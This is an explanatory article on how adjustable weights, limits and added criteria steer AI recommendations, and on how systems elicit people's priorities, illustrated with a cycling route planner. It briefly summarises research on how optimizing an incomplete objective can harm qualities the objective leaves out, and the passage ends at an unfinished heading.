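# Operator-adjustable decision criteria as a way to steer AI recommendations

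## What it means to adjust the criteria behind a recommendation

Many AI systems recommend one option out of many, such as a road, a treatment plan, or a post to read. When the options differ in several ways, the recommendation depends on which criteria the system uses and how much weight it gives each one. Operator-adjustable decision criteria are settings that let the people who use the system control some of these criteria and weights. For example, they can give safety more weight or rule out some options altogether.

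Suppose a cyclist asks a route planner for a way to work. One road is direct but carries fast traffic, while another route takes several minutes longer along quiet streets with a bike lane. The planner recommends the direct road, but when the cyclist raises the safety setting, it recommends the quiet route. The new setting changes only how many minutes the planner will add to the trip for a given gain in safety. The roads and the planner's information about them stay the same.

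Some cycling route planners already let users adjust the criteria behind a route. OpenTripPlanner, an open-source trip planner, lists three settings in its *Route Request* documentation for the relative importance of travel time, safety and flat terrain, each a number between 0 and 1. This control is called the "bicycle preference triangle" on the OpenStreetMap Wiki. In *BikeButler*, Hwang, O'Meara and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype they built for Seattle. It offers ready-made profiles such as "Slow and Safe" and "Fast and Loose", and eight sliders for cyclists who want to create their own. Seven sliders cover features of the street, such as slope, greenery and speed limit, and the eighth sets how much of a detour the cyclist will accept.

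### Scores, weights and limits

A criterion is a quality on which the system scores each option, such as speed or safety. *Multi-criteria analysis* (Dodgson, Spackman and colleagues, 2009), a manual for the British government, uses the example of a family buying a toaster. A table lists seven models in rows, with columns for price, evenness of toasting, number of drawbacks and a few features. Analysts then usually convert each column into scores from 0 for the least preferred option to 100 for the most preferred.

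A weight is a number saying how much one unit of a criterion's score counts in the total. The weighted sum is the total of an option's scores, each multiplied by its weight. For the cyclist:

total = (weight of speed × speed score) + (weight of safety × safety score)

The planner recommends the road with the highest total. Increasing the weight on safety raises the quiet road's total more than the fast road's, so once the weight is high enough, the planner switches to recommending the quiet road (the next section gives the numbers).

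A criterion's weight should depend on how much the options differ on it, as well as on how important it is. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, British government guidance last updated in May 2024, states that analysts must not derive weights from importance alone. Safety matters a great deal to a family buying a car, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, its weight should be low. The best car on each criterion scores 100 and the worst scores 0, so even a trivial gap in safety stretches across the whole scale, and a heavy weight would let that gap decide the purchase. BikeButler scores streets on fixed scales, so a small difference stays small. But its users still need to decide how much speed to give up for how much safety, and someone who drags a slider to the top because safety matters in general hasn't done that.

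In a weighted sum, a good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another. When that is unacceptable, a hard limit sets a condition that an option must meet whatever its other scores. The toaster family, for example, ruled out every model that fell below the top two grades for evenness of toasting, however cheap it was.

The same concern can be handled as a strict rule or as a penalty. OpenTripPlanner's wheelchair settings can exclude any stop that isn't explicitly marked as accessible, or allow the stop but penalize routes that use it. By default, the planner excludes stops without this mark but only penalizes elevators without it. A penalty is unsuitable for a traveller who cannot manage a single step, because a fast enough journey will outweigh it.

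Weighted sums also assume what Dodgson and colleagues call mutual independence of preferences, which means that how much a person likes an option's score on one criterion does not depend on its score on another. A cyclist who cares about bike lanes only where cars go fast violates this assumption, and no fixed pair of weights for lanes and traffic speed can express that preference. Working systems often modify the weighted sum. In BikeButler, a street that misses the cyclist's preference on any one quality loses its credit for the others, so lush greenery does not make up for broken pavement.

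An option is Pareto-optimal when no other option matches it on every criterion and beats it on at least one. Both of the cyclist's roads qualify, since one is faster and the other is safer. A third road that is slower than the quiet one and no safer does not qualify, and no balance between speed and safety favours it as long as both count for something. If someone still wants to take it, perhaps because it passes a good bakery, the list of criteria may be too short. Dodgson and colleagues advise checking for a missing criterion whenever one option beats another on some criteria and is worse on none.

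The operator is the person or organization that sets the criteria. The cyclist with the slider is both the operator and the recipient of the recommendation, but these are often different people. For example, OpenTripPlanner has a setting for how much spare time a passenger should have before boarding, so that the planner does not send people to the stop at the last second. Its documentation reserves this setting for transit agencies, so the agency is the operator, and passengers receive routes planned with the margin it chose.

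The developer is whoever builds the system and decides which criteria can change and by how much. Hwang and colleagues chose BikeButler's sliders and removed all highways from its map, which cyclists cannot undo. They also scored how suitable each type of street is for cycling, drawing partly on their own riding. A cyclist can make street type count for more or less, but cannot change the scores themselves, which are high for cycleways and low for primary roads.

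### What counts as an edit

Reweighting is the simplest edit to build, because every option already has a score on every criterion and the system only has to recalculate the weighted totals. Sliders can change the weights and also reverse a preference. BikeButler's sliders, for example, range from strongly wanting a quality to strongly avoiding it.

An operator can remove a criterion by setting its weight to zero, but adding one is harder because each option then needs a new score. A fixed panel of sliders offers no way to add anything. *I Want It That Way* (Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) presents MeetMate, a meeting-scheduling program designed to get around this. In the paper's example, a person sees a proposed day with more than two hours of back-to-back meetings and only then realizes that they want a 15-minute break. Few calendar tools have a setting for that. In MeetMate, the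 person types the wish in ordinary language, along with how much it matters. A large language model translates it into a function that can check any candidate time, and a separate, conventional optimization program searches for the times that fit best.

The remaining kind of edit sets a limit or excludes an outcome. OpenTripPlanner, for example, lets a request ban particular bike-rental networks or require parking with certain features. Different people often set the limits and the weights. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) starts from a common case in which the same hard constraints define what is possible for everyone, but each user has different preferences among the possibilities. Setting too many limits can leave nothing to recommend, a risk that reweighting does not carry.

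Correcting a single recommendation does not adjust the criteria behind it. Allen, Miller and colleagues built TRAINS-95 at the University of Rochester and described it in *Robust Understanding in a Dialogue System* (1996). The program let a person plan train routes by talking to it. In one session it showed a route from Detroit to Washington that ran into weather delays, and the user told it to go via Cincinnati instead. That fixed the route but did not affect the next one, because the program had no record that the user disliked delays. It had no criteria to edit; when several routes were possible, its planner chose among them at random.

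In practice, it can be hard to tell a correction to one recommendation from a change to the criteria. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) describes an in-between case called critiquing, in which the user rejects an item and asks for one with more or less of some attribute, such as a less expensive restaurant. A system could apply that request only to tonight's dinner or take it as evidence that price should always count for more. BikeButler takes the broader reading. Its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for individual stretches of road look like corrections, but each click moves the underlying sliders towards or away from streets of that kind. A cyclist who dislikes one stretch for a reason the sliders do not cover, such as a barking dog, will change the whole profile by accident.

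Adjusting the criteria is also different from retraining the model. Hwang and colleagues used a vision-language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to score the greenery and road surface in about 52,000 street photographs in advance. When a cyclist moves a slider, those scores stay the same and only their weight in choosing the route changes. If the model has scored a cracked street as smooth, raising the weight on smooth pavement makes the system more likely to send the cyclist down that street. To fix the mistake, the developer has to change the scores or the model that produced them, which affects every user.

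### Where the idea comes from

The arithmetic comes from multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for choosing between options that each have strengths and weaknesses. Its theory goes back to work on rational choice by John von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern and Leonard Savage in the 1940s and 1950s. Dodgson and colleagues credit the practical breakthrough to Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, who in 1976 published procedures that decision makers could follow. People still judge what matters and use computers for the calculations. Because the scores and weights are written down, anyone who disagrees can point to the number they would change.

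The back-and-forth between person and program comes from mixed-initiative planning, a line of work that includes TRAINS-95 and Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), on combining automated services with direct control by the user. In the proceedings of the *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling* (2005), Arthur Kirkpatrick, Bistra Dilkina and William Havens defined the approach as a person and a program taking turns working towards one solution, each contributing something the other does not. They also explained why the person needs a way to add constraints. The people who build a model of a problem may forget a feature until they see a "solution" that violates it. Other features are too specific to be worth programming, or do not fit the model's format. They suspected that every field has some features like these.

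Preference elicitation, the third source, means finding out a person's priorities from ratings, comparisons, choices or corrections. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) traces it through decision analysis, marketing science and AI. People asked directly for their weights may not have any yet. Lawless and colleagues draw on a large body of psychology research which holds that people construct their preferences while they decide. If so, people use a slider both to communicate their priorities and to work out what they are, by moving it and looking at the result.

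### Three tests of success

"Does it work?" can mean several things here, and researchers have measured different ones. Three tests will recur:

1. Match: the recommendation fits the priorities that the person stated.
2. Outcome: the result is better by an independent measure, one that does not rely on the system's own scores.
3. Control: the person feels in charge of the result.

Suppose the cyclist sets safety to the maximum in OpenTripPlanner. The route moves to streets with better safety scores, so the system passes on match. The cyclist sees the route change on the map and probably feels in control, but the ride may not be any safer. OpenTripPlanner's *Troubleshooting Routing* explains that the planner computes a street's safety score from its incline and its tags, the labels that volunteers attach to streets in OpenStreetMap. Lower scores are better, so a bike lane can get 0.6, while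 a sandy surface gets 100. These scores are judgements about riding conditions and don't draw on crash records, so a painted lane through a junction where drivers keep hitting cyclists would still score well.

A route planner with no settings that always recommended the road with the fewest recorded crashes might do very well on outcome. It would fail on control, and on match for anyone who needed a faster route. A slider that had no effect on the route could pass on control alone if the route happened to change for another reason soon after the user moved it.

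To test for match, someone has to decide which statement of priorities to use. A person's stated priorities can change within a minute, as when they ask for a break only after seeing a packed afternoon. It also matters whose priorities are used, since an agency's boarding margin can match what the agency wants and still annoy passengers.

Judging a recommendation by its outcome requires something to measure. Allen and colleagues chose their task so that they could time each session and grade the final routes. A music recommendation has no comparable measure. Even sound scores and honest weights do not guarantee a good outcome, because the analysis cannot show that the top-scoring option does more good than harm, as Dodgson and colleagues point out. Doing nothing might have been better, but it was not among the options compared.

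Control is the easiest to ask about and to misread because it concerns a feeling. It also includes being able to undo changes as well as make them. One cyclist who tried an early version of BikeButler asked, "I'm worried about changing [these preferences], can I go back?" The later version saves every earlier profile.

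## How weights, limits and added criteria change the recommendation

Suppose the cyclist's planner finds three routes and scores each one from 0 to 1 on speed and on safety, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Route | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A, the direct road | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B, a road in between | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C, the quiet route | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A single slider sets w, the weight on speed, anywhere from 0 to 1. Safety gets the rest, 1 − w. The weighted sums are then:

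- A: 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.7w
- B: 0.5w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5
- C: 0.2w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.7w

A and C tie at w = 0.5, where both total 0.55. Above that point A wins, and below it C wins.

### Why most slider movements change nothing

When a cyclist moves the slider from 0.9 to 0.6, the weight on safety quadruples, but the planner still recommends A, the direct road. Moving it from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the recommendation to the quiet road. The totals change smoothly with the slider, but there are only three routes, so the recommendation stays the same until two totals cross and then switches.

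With more options, the recommendation changes in smaller but still uneven jumps. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes a chat program, tried out at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, that turns typed requests into settings for an optimizer. In one test on past data from a city with 449 orders and 284 couriers, equal weights on three criteria gave a total delivery delay of 368 minutes. Raising the weight on delivery delay to 0.8 cut the total to 288 minutes. Raising it to 0.9 saved only three more minutes and added 35 minutes to the couriers' travel time to the pickup points.

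### The route that never wins

Route B is Pareto-optimal, since A is less safe and C is slower, but no slider position selects it. B beats A only when w is below 3/7 (about 0.43) and beats C only when w is above 4/7 (about 0.57), so it never beats both. At w = 0.5, where the cyclist gives speed and safety equal weight, B ranks last even though it is the evenly balanced route.

A chart with speed on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis shows why. Points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, whose tilt depends on w. The winner is the last route this line touches as it slides outward from the bottom-left corner. B, at (0.5, 0.5), is slightly closer to that corner than the line joining A and C, which runs through (0.55, 0.55). Whatever its tilt, the sliding line therefore reaches B before it reaches at least one of A and C.

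An option like B is called "unsupported". It would win near the middle of the slider if it scored 0.56 on both criteria, but the cyclist can change only the weights. When the options form a continuous range, there are likewise options that no weights can select wherever the frontier of Pareto-optimal options curves inward. *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026) reports such inward curves in structural design, where engineers trade stiffness against the amount of material.

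The Chebyshev rule does pick B. It measures how far each option falls short of a perfect score and chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Write s₁ for an option's score on the first criterion and w₁ for that criterion's weight, and the two rules are:

- Weighted sum: choose the option with the largest w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ
- Chebyshev: choose the option with the smallest max[w₁(1 − s₁), w₂(1 − s₂), …, wₙ(1 − sₙ)]

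Equal weights scale every shortfall by the same factor, so they don't affect which option wins. Option A falls short by 0.1 on speed and 0.8 on safety, B by 0.5 on both, and C by 0.8 on speed and 0.1 on safety. B wins because its largest shortfall is 0.5, compared with 0.8 for A and C. If the slider sets the two weights to w and 1 − w, B wins when w is between about 0.38 and 0.62.

On the chart, options with the same largest shortfall lie along a right-angled corner instead of a straight line, and a corner can reach into a dent. Every Pareto-optimal option wins under the Chebyshev rule for some set of weights. *GaussianPSL* (2025) repeats this known result and warns that nobody knows those weights in advance.

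The drawback is that only the worst criterion counts. If a new traffic light scheme raised A's speed score from 0.9 to 1, A's overall score would not change under equal weights, because its largest shortfall is on safety. A fourth route scoring 0.6 on speed and 0.5 on safety would tie with B, even though it is better. The version in ParetoChat adds a small multiple of the weighted sum to break such ties. It also lets the user replace the perfect score with a target, such as a delivery time of around 30 minutes.

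*GraphAllocBench* (2026) finds that most methods for combining several goals in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, still use weighted sums because they are simple. Sometimes the choice of rule makes little difference. *Harmony Harness* (2026), on automatically improving the software that surrounds an AI agent, uses the Chebyshev rule but reports that its objectives barely conflicted. On one benchmark, a single design ended up best on both objectives, so a weighted sum would have missed nothing.

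### A weight is an exchange rate

When the planner scores options by a weighted sum, with weight w on speed and 1 − w on safety, one extra point of speed offsets the loss of w/(1 − w) points of safety. At w = 0.6, it offsets the loss of 1.5 points.

The effect of a weight depends on the units of the scores it multiplies. Suppose the developer starts scoring safety out of 10, so that A, B and C get 2, 5 and 9, and changes nothing else. A now wins only if w is above 10/11, about 0.91. With the slider still at 0.6, the recommendation switches from A to C, although neither the roads nor the cyclist's wishes have changed.

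The ends of the scale also affect the recommendation. A tenth of the speed scale is 2 minutes if the scale runs from a 20-minute trip to a 40-minute one, and 6 minutes if it runs from 20 to 80. When the fastest and slowest options on the list set the ends of the scale, adding a useless option can change which option is recommended.

Swing weighting is the usual way to tie weights to the scale. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British officials, sets out the procedure. In the cyclist's case, the cyclist imagines a route that is worst on both criteria, taking 40 minutes with fast traffic throughout, and says which single improvement would be more welcome, a 20-minute trip or the quietest streets. That improvement gets 100 points. If the other is worth half as much, it gets 50, and dividing each score by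 the total of 150 gives weights of 0.67 and 0.33.

ParetoChat does nothing like this. Ceyhan assumes that the optimizer has already put the objectives on comparable scales and gives the language model no information about them. If the assumption is wrong, a user who asks for an equal balance will not get one.

Multiplying all the safety scores by 10 does not help B, because it stretches the whole chart and B stays behind the line. Scoring with diminishing returns can help. The Government Analysis Function gives the example of a call-handling system, where going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points but going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. Taking the square root of each route's scores is a simple way to get diminishing returns. With equal weights, A and C would then total 0.698 and B would total 0.707. A scoring decision that the cyclist never sees can therefore determine whether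 any slider position leads to B.

Another way around the problem of units is to multiply the scores instead of adding them. The weighted product raises each score to the power of its weight:

- Weighted product: choose the option with the largest s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₙ^wₙ

With equal weights, A and C each get the square root of 0.18, about 0.42, and B gets 0.5. B wins from about w = 0.39 to 0.61, because one poor score lowers a product more than it lowers a sum. Scoring safety out of 10 no longer changes the ranking, because it multiplies every route's result by the same factor.

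The two rules can give very different results. Triantaphyllou, Shu and colleagues (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, apply both to the same three alternatives and four criteria. The sums are 21.5, 22 and 22 (the chapter prints 20 for the third, an arithmetic error). The first alternative has the lowest sum but ranks first by the product.

If the worst option on each criterion scores 0, multiplying the scores gives the slowest route a total of 0, however safe it is. Multiplication also rules out some Pareto-optimal options whatever the weights. If B scored only 0.42 on both criteria, it would still be Pareto-optimal, but no weights would give it the largest product, while the Chebyshev rule with equal weights would still choose it. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) makes a similar tradeoff by using a scoring rule with curved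 lines of equal value. This rule can't select some options, but the best option is easier to compute than under a rule whose lines have a sharp corner.

### Testing how firm a recommendation is

Sensitivity analysis measures how far the inputs can move before the ranking changes. For the three routes, that depends mostly on how far w is from 0.5. A cyclist with w at 0.8 can be fairly vague about priorities and still get A. At 0.52 the result is fragile, and the scores matter as much as the weight. Correcting C's speed score from 0.2 to 0.26 would make C win.

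With more criteria, the weak spot is harder to guess. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* works through an example with four policy options, of which two are serious contenders:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 25% | 50% | 10% | 15% | |
| Leader | 100 | 75 | 75 | 100 | 85 |
| Runner-up | 80 | 100 | 40 | 30 | 78.5 |

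Changing the weights to 20, 60, 10 and 10 puts the runner-up ahead by 83 to 82.5. A group that agreed on the first set of weights after debate could easily have agreed on the second.

The recommendation is more sensitive to the weight on criterion 4 than to the weight on criterion 2, even though criterion 2 has half the total weight. If only one weight changes, reversing the order would require lowering criterion 4 from 15 to below 5.7 or raising criterion 2 from 50 to more than 76. The two options are 70 points apart on criterion 4 and 25 points apart on criterion 2, so each point of weight on criterion 4 changes the gap between their totals almost three times as much. Dropping either criterion 1 or criterion 3 would not change the leader.

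The answer also depends on how one measures the change. Criterion 2 needs the smaller adjustment when each adjustment is measured as a percentage of the criterion's own weight, 52% against 62%. In the extreme case, the family is choosing among equally safe cars, and no change to the weight on safety can reverse the order. *A sensitivity analysis approach for some deterministic multi-criteria decision-making methods* (Triantaphyllou and Sanchez, 1997) gives a general method for testing both weights and scores.

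### A low weight is not a limit

Suppose the cyclist wants the fastest route that is not dangerous, and counts anything below 0.4 on safety as dangerous. No slider position selects that route. With a low weight on safety the planner picks A, which is dangerous, and at a higher weight it switches to C, the slowest of the three. A hard limit of 0.4 on safety removes A before the planner compares the routes. The planner then picks B whenever w is above 4/7, including at w = 1, where safety has no weight.

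Limits can therefore reach options that weights cannot. The ε-constraint method, a standard technique, optimizes one criterion and sets limits on all the others. Varying those limits can find unsupported options as well as supported ones. However, a small change in a limit can also suddenly rule out options. Raising the safety limit from 0.5 to 0.51 removes B, and raising it above 0.9 removes every option.

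Under strict priority, which specialists call lexicographic ordering, the system gets the best possible result on the first criterion and uses the others only to choose among ties. ParetoChat supports this, but in the test with 449 orders it gave delivery delay strict priority only after the user named the lexicographic method. The user first asked for the plan with the least delay, and the program put a weight of 0.8 on delay. When the user asked for less delay and asked what the minimum was, the program used the same weights and returned the same plan. After a third request, it raised the weight to 0.9.

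The delay was 285 minutes, the same as with a weight of 0.9, so the mistranslation made little difference here. But the question was whether 285 minutes was the minimum, and a weighted sum could not establish that. Ceyhan concludes that the program must show its weights so that users can catch such errors.

Strict priority can also go much further than a user intended. When the same user asked for the least pickup delay, the program did give it strict priority. Compared with the equal-weights plan, this cut pickup delay by 4 minutes but raised delivery delay from 368 minutes to 2,034 and travel to the pickup points from 476 to 853. A limit of, say, five minutes might have worked better, but the company's optimizer accepts only weights and strict priorities.

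### Criteria that nobody listed

None of these rules can protect a quality that the planner does not score. If the direct road also has the worst air, and air quality is not a criterion, no weight or limit will account for it. ParetoChat has the same gap, as Ceyhan acknowledges, because it does not check for missing criteria.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) starts from the premise that designers cannot list everything people care about, and argues that omissions do more harm the harder a system optimizes. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the problem to writing a contract. Contracts leave things out because drafters make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking of every case is too expensive. Similarly, AI designers make errors, some values are hard to measure, and engineering is expensive.

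Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. The true value is the sum of four amounts: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. Attention and screen space are scarce, so the squares of these amounts can add up to no more than 100. The designers have the system maximize only revenue and engagement quality, because the other two are hard to measure.

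An even split would give revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being a value of 5 each, for a total of 20. Maximizing only revenue and engagement gives those two about 7.1 each and leaves diversity and well-being at zero (assuming they can go no lower), for a total of 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, the true value rises at first, levels off and then falls. They tried every pair of attributes as the objective, and each time the true value eventually fell below its starting level.

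The core of the proof is to suppose that the system has finished optimizing while some unlisted quality is still above its minimum. The system could then raise its score by reducing that quality slightly and using the freed resources to improve a listed one, so it had not finished. Every unlisted quality must therefore be at its minimum when optimization ends.

The minimum might be tolerable, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need further assumptions to show that the loss can exceed any amount one cares to name:

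- All the qualities compete for the same limited resources, and more of each is always better.
- The system pushes its objective as high as it will go.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when each further gain in a quality is worth less, or costs more, than the one before.
- At least one unlisted quality can fall very low.

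A route planner does not meet these conditions. It chooses from a fixed set of roads and cannot make the air worse to gain speed, so a missing criterion can make the outcome worse by at most the difference between the best and worst routes on the list. A feed that ranks posts for millions of people over many months is a closer fit, because it can influence what people write as well as what they read. Even there, the theorem describes a limit that real systems may never approach. NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), described the results as interesting in its meta-review but raised a concern about how far they apply to current real-world settings.

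One response is to restrain the optimizer, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among works that propose limiting optimization power. In the model, any gain on the objective is a real gain if the system leaves every unlisted quality unchanged. But it is hard to build a system that doesn't affect things it hasn't been told about.

The other response is to let people change the objective along the way. In this version of the model, a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and either keeps the objective, replaces it or switches the system off. These checks are not enough by themselves, because a wasteful system might wreck something the objective leaves out for a tiny gain between two checks. The only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is therefore to switch the system off at once.

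Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the assumption that the system wastes nothing and lowers an unlisted quality only to raise a listed one. The person should then list the qualities where a small increase would currently add the most value for the resources it uses. For small enough changes, a higher score then guarantees a better result. In the recommender example, these qualities are the two that are currently lowest. As the system raises them, others become the lowest, and the person has to change the list again.

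For the cyclist, this would mean adding smooth pavement to the criteria after a rough ride, provided the safety score does not already count it. (A person who had decided on B beforehand could add a criterion for that reason alone.)

The guarantee holds only if the system changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up and does not interfere with the person's ability to change the objective. The person must also see the whole state of the world and know which qualities matter most in it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave uncertain preferences and the limits of human rationality to future work, so their proof does not show that real operators would choose the right criteria to add.

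## How a system learns which priorities a person has

A route planner needs the cyclist's weights to compute a weighted sum, but few cyclists could say whether they put 0.45 or 0.55 on speed. The planner recommends C, the quiet route, at 0.45 and A, the direct road, at 0.55. It can ask the cyclist for the numbers or infer them from what the cyclist picks and rejects.

### Asking for the numbers

In direct rating, the person gives each criterion points for importance, and the system divides each number by the total. In a common version called SMART, the person gives 10 points to the least important criterion and rates the rest against it. Swing weighting starts from the other end, with 100 points for the most welcome improvement from worst to best. (The Analytic Hierarchy Process has people compare criteria two at a time, which allows a consistency test that a later section explains.)

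In theory these methods should all produce the same weights, but in practice they don't. In *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen (1998) traces much of the difference to the starting number. People tend to move in even steps from whatever number the method gives them. The same person might rate four criteria 10, 20, 40 and 70 under SMART, and 70, 80, 90 and 100 under swing weighting. The order is the same, but the top criterion gets 50% of the total weight under SMART and 29% under swing weighting. Pöyhönen concludes that people are reporting a ranking, while the arithmetic treats their numbers as ratios.

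### Inferring weights from choices

Choosing between two routes is easier than producing a number. Suppose the planner starts by treating three speed weights, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, as equally likely. It shows the cyclist routes A and C, and the cyclist picks A.

The planner needs a rule for how likely that choice is under each weight. A logistic choice model assumes that people usually pick the option with the higher total, but make more "mistakes" when the totals are close:

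chance of picking A = 1 / (1 + e^(−5 × (total of A − total of C)))

The 5 is the slope, which measures how reliably the person follows their own weights. Bayes' rule then multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the observed choice and rescales the results to add up to 1.

| Speed weight | Total of A − total of C | Chance of picking A | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
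| 0.3 | −0.28 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.53 |

One choice shifts the probabilities without settling which weight is right. The average speed weight rises from 0.5 to 0.58, which is enough for the planner to recommend A. But the size of the shift depends on the slope, which is an assumption. With a slope of 20 instead of 5, the same choice would cut the probability that the speed weight is 0.3 to about 0.2%, and one accidental choice could badly mislead the planner.

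### Picking the next question

A common rule is to ask the question with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one that reduces the planner's uncertainty most on average. With three equally likely weights, the uncertainty is 1.58 bits. Asking about A and C removes 0.19 bits on average, while asking about A and B, or B and C, removes only 0.05, so the planner was right to start with A and C.

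The rule would then select the question about A and C again, because even after the first answer it has an expected gain of 0.15 bits, against 0.04 for the others. The model treats every answer as a new random draw, as if the cyclist could well answer differently the second time. People usually give the same answer again, so a practical system has to block repeated questions or generate new routes to compare.

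Boutilier and colleagues build their method on worst-case regret instead. The regret of a recommendation is how far its total falls short of the best route's total. If the speed weight could be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, the regret could reach 0.28 for A or C, but at most 0.19 for B. B is therefore the safest recommendation while the weight is unknown, even though no slider position selects it.

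The planner then asks the question whose least helpful answer leaves the smallest worst-case regret, which is again A against C. If the planner assumes the answer is correct, a cyclist who picks A must have a speed weight of at least 0.5, and no other option beats A in that range. This approach needs no probabilities, but a single careless answer can permanently exclude the true weight.

When every question costs money, it may also help to avoid asking about options the person would never choose. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) describes a program that helps someone choose a language model by showing them pairs of responses to the same prompt. It scores each model by its estimated appeal plus a bonus for uncertainty, so it favors models that look promising or that the user has hardly tried. Users can also add a comment such as "I need a cheap model". A second language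 model marks which candidates fit the comment, and the program raises their scores.

### Learning from corrections

If the planner suggests route A and the cyclist asks for something safer, this critique shows which criterion matters to the cyclist, unlike a choice between two routes. It doesn't show how much speed the cyclist would give up for safety.

LEAP (Learning Expertise from Air-Mission Planners) learns an expert's priorities from how they reorder a ranked list of flight plans. Yaman, Eskridge and colleagues (*Nudging Automated Planners with Learned User Preferences*, 2024) built it around an existing scheduler for cargo flights, whose code they did not want to change.

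In one example, four plans for taking cargo from Norfolk to Djibouti differ in lateness, crew type, quality of rest stops and flying hours. If the expert prefers the plan that arrives on time to one with two fewer flying hours and another with better rest stops, lateness must rank above flying hours and rest stops. The learning algorithm starts with every criterion at the top rank. For each pair of plans, it picks a winner by a vote among the highest-ranked criteria on which the plans differ. When the result contradicts the expert's preference, the algorithm lowers the criteria that favored the wrong plan by one rank. It goes through the pairs again until the ranks stop changing.

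This produces a strict priority order, which the experts found too rigid. With flying time in first place, the scheduler could delay cargo for days to save five minutes in the air. So LEAP also records exceptions. Whenever the expert moves up a plan that is worse on the first criterion but better on the second, LEAP adds the case to a decision tree. One tree ignores flying time when it saves less than half an hour and adds more than a day's delay.

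The tree can only place its thresholds at values in its data. Setting them more precisely would have taken many more comparisons, so Yaman and colleagues let the expert adjust the thresholds directly. In their experience, experts already had a figure in mind.

LEAP then applies these priorities by changing the scheduler's inputs and settings. To reduce lateness, for example, it sets the due date as a landing deadline and extends it six hours at a time until the scheduler finds a plan. Yaman and colleagues ran automated tests on five missions with every possible order of the four criteria. Two missions left so little room that LEAP rarely found a new plan. On the other three, the top plan always came from LEAP, although the original scheduler sometimes tied with it. The tests ranked plans by the same priorities that LEAP was trying to satisfy, so they measured how well the plans matched those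 priorities, not whether the missions would have gone better.

### Two biases in stated weights

The weight on a criterion should shrink when the options barely differ on it, but people adjust their weights too little. Researchers measure this adjustment with an index that is 1 for full adjustment and 0 for none. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the criteria's ranges and found too little adjustment with both methods they tried. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, puts their average index at 0.34.

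The method makes a large difference. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) compared three methods in two experiments. Monat reports that direct rating scored 0.12 and swing weighting 0.62. Trade-off questions, which ask how much of one thing a person would give up for another, scored between 0.63 and 0.78.

Even an index of 0.62 may reflect too little adjustment. In an example from Monat, a car buyer puts 70% of the weight on price and 10% each on fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and the most expensive one is the best on everything else. If the best car on each criterion scores 10 and the worst scores 0, the cheapest car gets 7 points and the most expensive gets 3, although their prices differ by only $200. Full adjustment would cut the weight on price to 18%, and the most expensive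 car would win easily. With an index of 0.62, price keeps 51% of the weight and the cheapest car still wins, by 5.1 to 4.9.

Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018) report in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* that showing people the ranges reduces the bias, and so does training them. Monat prefers to keep the weights and change the scale, so that it runs from the worst to the best price the buyer can imagine.

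The other bias is that splitting a criterion into parts tends to raise its total weight. All five splitting experiments that Marttunen and colleagues reviewed found that the weights changed. *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis* (Hämäläinen and Alaja, 2008) tested this with local residents and students, using a real decision about regulating a lake and river system. The bias has appeared even when researchers told people to avoid it.

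Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, suggest that people start from equal weights and then adjust too little. Suppose a cyclist's true weight on speed is 0.6, but the cyclist adjusts only halfway towards it. With two criteria, speed and safety, the weight on speed starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.55, so the planner recommends route A. If the developer splits safety into traffic, lighting and bike lanes, the weight on speed starts at 0.25 and ends at 0.425, and the planner recommends route C, assuming each route scores the same on all three parts as it did on safety.

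Pöyhönen found that splitting a criterion lowered its weight for some people, an effect that group averages had hidden. Marttunen and colleagues analysed 61 real environmental and energy decisions, and the structure of the list seemed to affect the weights. But they found no general tendency towards equal weights, which makes Jacobi and Hobbs's explanation less certain.

### Is there a weight to find?

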